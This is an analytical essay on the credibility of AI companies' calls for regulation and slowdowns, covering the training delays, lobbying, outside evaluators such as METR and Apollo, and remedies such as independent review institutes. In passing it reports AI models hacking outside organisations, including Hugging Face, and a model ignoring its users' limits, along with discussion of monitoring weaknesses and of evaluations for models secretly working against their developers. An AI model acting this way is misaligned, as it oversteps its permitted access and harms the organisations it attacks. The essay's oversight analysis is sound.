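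Later that week Vance told the companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) dismissed this as a pose that differed little in substance from Trump's support for the industry. But David Sacks also argued that the companies' leaders could slow down without anyone's permission, and the argument deserves an answer because no law obliges a company to train a model it thinks is dangerous.

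The companies cite competition as the reason for seeking a law instead of stopping alone. If Anthropic were 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival, stopping alone for six weeks would cut its lead to seven. If a law made both companies stop for six weeks, its lead would stay at 13. A company that cares about safety would prefer the law because its own restraint does little good if a less careful rival takes over. A company that cares only about profit would also prefer the law, because it keeps its lead and spends less on racing. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes the plan easier to adopt, but it also makes it hard to tell from a company's support whether safety or profit is the motive.

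*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks also called the November proposals regulatory capture, because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of testing and start-ups can't. He was especially concerned about the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would exempt most of those models but cover a challenger catching up with the leaders.

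In August, Sacks had called an earlier proposal for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he predicted it would slow the industry down "horribly". This is somewhat at odds with the idea that the leading companies want such a system for profit, since they have the most new models to submit. Both complaints could still be right if the delays harmed challengers even more.

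Trump rejected a slowdown in September, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. American officials responding to Amodei's essay feared that a slowdown would help China. By contrast, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly.

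### The customers' lawsuit

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Such agreements are suspect under competition law because customers usually benefit when rivals race to improve their products. If every company agrees to improve more slowly, subscribers may pay the same for less, and no company has to fear losing them.

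When Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei in September, a listener could take their endorsements as confirmation of the danger, because rivals had little reason to help Anthropic. In their suit, the subscribers treated the endorsements as evidence of collusion. The allegation alone doesn't show that the companies colluded, since several executives can publicly support a policy without having promised each other anything.

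Amodei had already written that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for an exemption.

The lawsuit and Sacks's advice put the companies in a difficult position. If they slow down together, they risk breaking competition law, and if they ask the government to coordinate them, Sacks accuses them of regulatory capture. A company that slows down alone avoids both problems and gives the strongest evidence that it is sincere, because it may lose ground to its rivals.

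### The stock-market listing

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest such offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. For months, critics had been linking the company's warnings to the sale.

Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous. But he argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that the industry should not police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. In a newsletter published the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he wrote that Amodei was very concerned, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

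Postponing the share sale would have been a costly signal, but it would also have gone against Amodei's stated strategy. He thinks a company that leads the industry can push its rivals towards safer practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company needs a great deal of money whether it is following that strategy or only trying to get rich, so the listing does not show whether Amodei is sincere. Karpf's main point, about conflicting interests, holds even if he is.

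Conservative critics went further. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic could not afford to let more competitors into the market unless its revenue kept accelerating. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claimed that the proposed rules would rely on safety organisations with close ties to Anthropic and its founders. The independence of those evaluators, however, does not determine whether the models are dangerous.

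Tech Trenches compares the dates of Anthropic's warnings with those of its launches and fundraising and finds that they repeatedly fall close together. The blogger concedes that this can't prove anyone planned the timing. With so many events, coincidences are also likely. If a company had 12 launches or financing events a year, spread evenly, about half of all dates would fall within a week of one, so about half of its warnings would look well timed even if it chose their dates at random.

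The blogger notes that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. The company told investors that it had put off training a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft. It listed this among the risks to the business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The blogger says Anthropic presented the same fact to two audiences, first as a risk and later as leadership. But the prospectus makes the claim of a delay more credible, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Even the blogger accepts for this reason that some kind of delay took place.

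### Support from people who did not trust the companies

Some politicians wanted regulation because they distrusted the companies. In December Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed why he could not be trusted and why Congress had to pass laws. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) explains that Warren saw Nvidia as an example of how technology billionaires can't reliably police themselves. Her argument for regulation does not depend on believing an AI executive. Amodei made a similar argument in his November essay, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

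Legislators nevertheless moved slowly. After the September essay, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. On 29 September the companies signed an accord with Trump that allowed for future regulation but relied mainly on voluntary steps, such as having auditors assess safety. Eleven weeks after the essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

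The prospects for a law improved after the midterms. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* attributes this to Democratic victories and growing public concern about AI. The companies could therefore get some of what they asked for without persuading many people of their good faith. The Associated Press expects some sceptical Republicans to help, though Trump has resented anything that might hold the industry back.

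Safety researchers supported many of the measures but thought them too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, backed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He expected arguments over which models the government should block, but preferred them to trusting companies to weigh the public interest against their own. He disagreed with Amodei about the basic plan and wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement, because he thought making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead over China.

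Mowshowitz's reaction was also mixed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he strongly agreed that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm, but he called the safety standard that Anthropic offers the industry "woefully inadequate". Others were more critical. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory, and more than a hundred people protested in San Francisco.

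Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, was only partly right that the November proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI should become relative to people, and Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said that week that there was no way forward without regulation. These statements supported regulation in general, but none committed the speaker to Amodei's five elements, and OpenAI's included no threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

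### What did the delays cost?

Along with the November proposals, Amodei listed steps Anthropic had already taken. OpenAI had shelved a model two months earlier. A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if a purely self-interested company would have avoided it, so the table shows what the company gave up with each step and a selfish reason for taking it.

| Step | What the company gave up | Selfish reason to do it | What outsiders can check |
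|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | Time in a close race | Protecting a valuable model from theft | Anthropic's own documents |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before a new frontier model helps build stronger ones | Two weeks of research help from each model | A better reputation at little cost | Nothing yet announced |
| Anthropic moves more than 100 additional staff to safety work | Their work on more capable models | Better security and more reliable products | Very little |
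| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales, and the planned launch date | Avoiding another damaging incident | That the model did not go on sale |

Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not finished by January.

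Lifland's estimates suggest that the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds. According to his group's model of AI progress, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress that his group expects, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait, which few people noticed, may therefore have mattered much more than the delay that made the headlines. These figures are very uncertain and measure progress in AI rather than lost income, but a company that loses only a few days of progress has not given up much of its lead.

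The reasons for the delay also weaken it as a signal, because a selfish company that thought far enough ahead might have chosen the same six weeks. Anthropic wanted more time to protect its model weights, the files that contain everything a model has learned. Any owner would want to guard them, since a thief who copied them could run the model without paying for its development. Anthropic also wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Better alignment serves the public, but customers will also pay for it.

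The 14-day rule has fewer selfish advantages, apart from good publicity. During those two weeks, Anthropic won't use the new model for research that makes future models more capable, though it may use it for work on safety and security. But Anthropic decides which work belongs to which category. Tech Trenches complains that the company has not promised to let anyone check the 14 days or to publish a record of what the model did. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. Until someone outside the company can confirm that it keeps the rule, outsiders have little reason to rely on the promise.

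Staff transfers are harder to fake inside a company because employees know who has changed jobs. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that make its models more capable, before it announced more than 100 further transfers, including some senior technical leaders. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) also reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. A selfish company would also want those flaws fixed, but it would be less willing to take senior researchers away from its next product, so the transfers are somewhat better evidence of sincerity than the repairs. However, Anthropic could move the staff back at any time.

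Two further steps attracted little attention. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its staff's use of another while tests continued. If the postponed models were otherwise ready to sell, postponing them probably cost the company more than moving a training date. But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had new products to sell in the meantime.

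Anthropic's earlier delay of Mythos was a more impressive sacrifice than a six-week delay, if Amodei's account is right. He wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months.

OpenAI's decision is the easiest to observe. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. OpenAI lost the sales it would have made and some of the benefit of training the model. It also had a strong selfish reason to hold the model back. Its models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and a product that ignored its users' limits could have brought lawsuits and stricter laws. The gap was short, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

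Anthropic's share price doesn't establish how much its measures cost the company. The shares rose by more than 10% at one point on 30 November, possibly because investors thought a better reputation was easily worth six weeks. But the shares were also recovering from a fall the week before, and funds that track a major index had to buy them that day.

### Did any critic change position?

Two of Anthropic's rivals changed their tone, but they did so before the November measures. Altman had accused the company of "fear-based marketing" in April. In September he agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. Musk had joined in the criticism of Anthropic in October 2025, and eleven months later he wrote that Amodei was right. Security failures that summer, including one at Altman's own company, explain Altman's change better than any sacrifice by Anthropic does. Altman had also never denied that some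 AI models were dangerous, so his position changed less than his joke suggested.

Trump's position also shifted slightly. He rejected a slowdown in mid-September but signed the voluntary accord at the end of the month, which let him acknowledge the problem without imposing anything on the industry.

Sacks did not change his view of Anthropic. He said in May 2025 that it was exaggerating legitimate concerns and must have an agenda, and he has accused it of seeking regulatory capture ever since. The delays gave him little reason to reconsider, because he objects to the law Anthropic wants. A company that hoped to burden its competitors might well accept a six-week delay to look responsible.

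Tech Trenches accepted that a delay had probably happened and considered parts of Amodei's plan better than a similar one from Hassabis, but still described the announcement as the same old song. Lifland gave Anthropic some credit for the 14-day rule, though he already wanted AI to slow down. The November measures seem to have impressed people who shared their purpose without making others less suspicious. However, these reactions came within days, and critics who change position usually take longer.

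### What the polls found

Polls show that most people distrust those who run AI companies, and that far more people welcome a slowdown than oppose one.

| Date | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Survey of computer science professors | 56% called executives' requests for regulation disingenuous |
| March 2026 | Quinnipiac | 5% said organisations that represent their interests are developing AI |
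| May 2026 | co/efficient | Net ratings: Amodei −33, Altman −51, Zuckerberg −66 |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders |
| September 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | 55% called a slowdown good and 13% called it bad |

The survey dates from 2023, the year Altman asked the Senate for licences, so suspicion of such requests predates the 2026 dispute. The professors knew the technology well, but they couldn't tell from that what an executive privately wants. Their answers also concern motives, and a professor could think a request disingenuous and still favour the regulation.

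In the May survey, Amodei had a higher net rating than Altman or Zuckerberg, though all three ratings were negative. A net rating is the percentage of people with a favourable view of someone minus the percentage with an unfavourable one. The survey doesn't show that Amodei's warnings made him more trusted, because the three men differ in many other ways, including how well known they are and what their companies sell. Zuckerberg had also spent years defending Facebook against criticism. A consultancy published the survey, which is another reason for caution about the exact figures.

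The two September results look contradictory if one assumes that people worry about AI because its makers tell them to. If both polls describe the same public, at least 29% of people must both distrust AI leaders and welcome a slowdown, since 74% and 55% add up to 129%. The real overlap may be much larger.

There are good reasons to hold both views. Someone who thinks untrustworthy people control a powerful technology has more cause to worry about it. People who trusted AI companies completely might let the companies set their own pace.

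Several incidents also gave the public evidence that did not depend on the companies' warnings, and each made AI look more dangerous and its makers less reliable. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its systems a week before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In September, Google acknowledged that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

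People may also want a slowdown for reasons the executives did not emphasise. Amodei's case rested on the risk of losing control of AI systems, but someone worried mainly about their job could give the same answer to the Reuters/Ipsos question. The 55% who agreed with slowing down therefore did not necessarily share his reasons.

No poll isolates the effect of dual roles. A person may distrust AI leaders because they sell AI while campaigning for laws about it, but also because they are rich, work in technology, or make products that have caused harm. Only an experiment that randomly varied the speaker's roles could separate these reasons. The polls asked people what they thought of the leaders and of the slowdown, so they can't show how much more support the slowdown would have had if someone else had proposed it.

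## What could make a company's policy advice more credible?

An AI developer will always have a financial interest in AI law, but it can reduce how much of its advice others have to take on trust. It can let outsiders check its claims, have an institute it doesn't control do some of the research, and keep its scientists' work separate from its lobbyists'. It can also publish what it asks legislators for and make promises that others can check. A company that adopted only one of these remedies could still mislead people in ways that another would have prevented.

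### What outside evaluators may see and publish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, has worked with AI companies for years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the early work as informal. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman each promised to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

Anthropic described its arrangement with METR a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to redactions without revealing the removed content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants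 s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic fixed the categories in advance and encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares these agreements with the one between Anthropic and METR.

| Agreement | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
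|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No broad survey of other training runs |
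| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but pointed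 out that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. A company has a fair reason to want this rule, since an employee may be mistaken, but it gives OpenAI a say in whether the evidence most likely to embarrass it is published. Apollo can at least reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

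The restriction on Transluce matters more to legislators, because AI companies' strongest models are often unreleased. If Transluce finds a serious fault in an unreleased model, it can tell OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know about some of the gaps.

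Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI must also approve individual evaluators in many cases. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Transluce explains that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest. This is reasonable, but a company could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic.

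### What the evaluators have found

Access has already given the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

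In November, METR published its own assessment of Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

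Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White (2026) accepted in the reply that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Both reasons are plausible, and the second is also a safety reason if one thinks AI is advancing too quickly. But the MPs still had to trust METR's reading of evidence they couldn't see.

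METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That is much broader than the categories of redaction the company had announced three weeks earlier. METR had started work in August, which may explain the difference, but a legislator should ask which terms will apply to the next report.

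Evaluators also have too few people. OpenAI gave two METR employees and another researcher six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

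### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but METR lacks the examiners' state authority and is there because Anthropic invited it.

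Gyges also traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR split off from, and later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected this money to reach METR but admits to having no proof.

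METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it acknowledges that they give it free access and tokens. Its policy on personal donations seems to have become stricter. In an older forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from some employees of AI companies, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. This rule does not exclude money from a foundation whose donors own Anthropic shares. METR's *Updates* records that it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so it could probably survive the loss of one $10 million grant, but its access to Anthropic would be much harder to replace.

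METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its funding is. In October, its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic had the right to veto the review under an agreement that predated the October terms, but it made no redactions.

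An evaluator under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to publish that. But the review accepted the company's main conclusion and didn't threaten any of its sales. It would be a harder test of independence if METR decided that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model, and social ties might matter most in a close judgement of that kind.

Evidence from another industry suggests that changing who chooses and pays the evaluator would help. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the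 factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most. Random assignment would be difficult in AI, where only a handful of organisations can do the evaluations.

Anthropic is developing a more commercial form of evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. The investment could ease the shortage of evaluators, but it gives Accenture a strong reason to please Anthropic.

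### Research that companies fund but do not control

American carmakers faced a similar problem in the late 1970s. Congress had made them responsible for showing that new emission controls didn't create new health hazards, but few people would have believed their studies. In 1980 they and the Environmental Protection Agency set up the Health Effects Institute, which still gets roughly half its core funding from each.

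Several rules keep the funders from influencing the results. The institute's board is independent of them, and its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the studies. A second committee, which has no part in choosing them, reviews the finished work and publishes a commentary alongside it. The institute publishes results whether or not they suit the funders, and it doesn't recommend policies.

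Its best-known test concerned a study it had not funded. In 1993, Harvard researchers reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. When the EPA used the findings to propose limits on fine particles, industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality, and critics accused it of hiding weak evidence.

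Harvard asked the institute to arrange a reanalysis. The institute chose a new team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and appointed a separate panel to oversee it. Krewski's team received the confidential data, compared samples of it with the original records, repeated the calculations and found an increase of 28%. It then tried many other statistical models and added variables that the first researchers had left out. The link between pollution and death remained, though it was stronger among people with less education. A second, larger study that the team reanalysed also showed a link with sulphur dioxide, so fine particles might not have been the whole explanation.

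Byrne's committee lacked something like this when Anthropic refused to release the full METR report. Neither carmakers nor regulators had to see the confidential Harvard data, because both had reason to trust the people who did. A comparable institute for AI could examine the evidence that companies redact and tell legislators whether it supports the published conclusion.

However, the process was slow. Krewski's team reported in 2000, three years after the EPA issued its standard, and an AI company may replace its best model several times in three years. The reanalysis also didn't satisfy every opponent, and a committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed the EPA for the data in 2013. Experiments also give little reason to expect government funding alone to reassure the public. In the experiments with Kellogg's, adding a government agency to the research team made no reliable difference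 to how fair people thought the team was, though those participants didn't read about any rules limiting the company's control.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers to study AI risks. The fund began in 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, administered it until the forum took over in 2025. No government supplies half of the money, and the fund has no equivalent of the independent board or second review committee. It was designed to give grants, not to settle disputes about findings by the forum's members.

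Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which, like the Health Effects Institute, combines public money with contributions from companies, including Anthropic. But the project mainly pays for new research. A legislature could require every frontier developer to contribute to a joint institute and to give the institute's reviewers confidential data. Without such a requirement, the company with the most to hide could refuse to take part.

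### Separating researchers from lobbyists and sellers

A cheaper remedy is to separate jobs within the company. Researchers can decide what to publish without asking the policy team, and someone outside both teams can decide their pay and promotion. The company still has an interest in the policy, but this separation makes it harder for a lobbyist to hold back an inconvenient result or for a sales manager to soften a warning.

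Wall Street has tried separating the people who give advice from those with a commercial interest in it. Banks used to let their investment bankers influence the analysts who advised the public on shares, and the analysts praised companies that the bankers wanted as clients. A 2003 settlement with ten large firms separated the two groups and barred bankers from influencing analysts' pay. Ohad Kadan and colleagues found in 2009 that analysts at banks with ties to a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares. They were still reluctant to criticise it, though, and analysts' recommendations overall became less informative. Regulators imposed this separation and could punish a bank that broke it, while an AI company's internal rules usually depend on the company to set and enforce them.

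AI companies have put more effort into oversight at the top than into separating their research and policy teams. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, to choose some of its directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings and can hear complaints about access. These bodies might stop a reckless decision, but they don't separate research from policy. The same executives approve the models, describe their dangers and propose the laws. When Clark used Anthropic's model test results in his Berkeley speech, he was one of the people responsible for the company's policy work.

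WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two of OpenAI's economic researchers had left amid complaints that the company was reluctant to publish work on AI's harm to jobs. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for OpenAI. If a company holds back research on its products' harms, everything it publishes may be accurate and still give legislators too optimistic a picture.

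Separation also fails if researchers are afraid to speak. In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The stated reason was improper sharing of information during work with an outside partner. Mowshowitz thinks the firings, justified or not, could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, and the three researchers have an interest in how people see their dismissal, but the remaining employees' fear of being fired is no less real because of these interests.

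Lobbyists who were completely separated from researchers would give worse advice. A better rule would let researchers inform the policy team but give that team no power over what the researchers publish. Both groups would still have a stake in the company's success through their shares, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether managers followed the rule.

### Publishing what the company asks for

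Leicht wants Anthropic to withdraw from some of its political activity. A company that keeps lobbying could publish its position on each bill, its letters, its proposed amendments and its political spending. Legislators could then see which clauses it fought hardest for, which would make its motives clearer.

The law requires only part of this. Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must file quarterly reports listing the bills and issues they lobbied on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, the lobbyists they employed and an estimate of what they spent. They don't have to state whether they supported a bill, which legislators they met or what changes they wanted. Employees count as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying, so a chief executive who visits a few senators may never be named in the reports.

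The rules on political money leave a similar gap. Super PACs must name their donors, but advocacy nonprofits generally don't have to. The public knows about Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action largely because the company announced it.

The European Union requires more disclosure about meetings. Companies that want to meet senior officials generally have to join its Transparency Register, where they report their approximate annual lobbying spending and the main laws they hope to influence. European commissioners and members of the European Parliament must publish their meetings with lobbyists. But a record that a company met an official about the AI Act doesn't show whether the company wanted a stricter rule or an exemption.

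Fuller disclosure of lobbying is feasible. Colorado requires lobbyists to report whether they are supporting, opposing, trying to amend or just monitoring a bill. Anthropic's public letter on SB 1047 went further by listing the changes it wanted, so critics could later count how many legislators had accepted. The company could have avoided the resulting criticism by lobbying in private, which gives other companies a reason not to follow its example.

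Publication also lets people correct mistakes. According to Mowshowitz, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best explained by misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. The company later walked back that claim. If it had made the claim only in a private meeting, a legislator might have gone on believing it.

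A company's disclosures should also cover the trade associations that lobby for it. Even then, it could publish demands it doesn't expect to win while its lobbyists concentrate on other demands. Disclosing a conflict of interest can also lead advisers to exaggerate more, as it did in the coin-jar experiment. Publishing an exact amendment carries less of this risk than making a general admission of self-interest, because readers can judge the amendment itself.

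### Promises that others can check

A company can also commit itself before it knows what it will have to give up to keep its promise. For example, it might promise not to release a model that reaches a set score on a test for dangerous abilities until specific safeguards are in place. If the test, the threshold and the required response are all clear, people can later check whether the company kept its promise. The promises by Philip Morris and DuPont to stop selling harmful products had none of these details.

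Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has been more specific since its first version in 2023, but Anthropic still assesses itself against it. METR thinks it plausible that the company's July 2026 models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so the disagreement may not have mattered much in practice. But it shows that the result of applying a seemingly objective threshold can depend heavily on who measures it.

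Companies can also break a promise without noticing. Anthropic runs filters that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, those filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access. Customers and legislators had no way to detect the lapse and learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it in August 2026. The disclosure is to the company's credit, but the lapse shows that a written commitment doesn't prove a safeguard is working.

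The third version of Anthropic's framework caused a different problem, because it dropped the company's commitments to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. A company can have respectable reasons to revise such a policy, since the science of testing changes and rivals may not hold back too. But critics had valued the old version because it was supposed to apply even when rivals kept going.

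How much trust a revision should cost depends on its timing and on who approves it. Suppose a legislator thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. A promise is about to become expensive, and at that point 30% of sincere companies and 90% of cynical ones would weaken it. If the company does so, the chance that it is sincere falls from 50% to 25%. Now suppose an outside panel must approve any change and rejects most of those without a good reason, so that 25% of sincere companies but only 15% of cynical ones succeed. An approved revision would then raise the chance to about 63%. (These figures are invented, and a panel that the company controlled would not have this effect.)

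Experiments suggest that candour affects how well trust recovers. In a 2006 study by Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow, people played a repeated game in which they could entrust money to a partner, who sometimes kept it all. Trust recovered if the partner then behaved well for several rounds, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. When the partner had also lied about what they would do, trust never fully recovered. A student playing for a few dollars is in a very different situation from a legislator dealing with a company, but the result supports announcing a revision early and explaining what it removes, rather than quietly reinterpreting the old text.

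A company's strongest commitments are the ones it can't revise alone. It can write them into contracts with evaluators or customers, or support a law that makes them binding. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers can still change the framework if they publish the new version with a justification, so the law makes revisions visible without preventing them. Companies may also respond to such a law by promising less. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for legal compliance that contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. A legislature that wants firm commitments may therefore have to set the minimum requirements itself.

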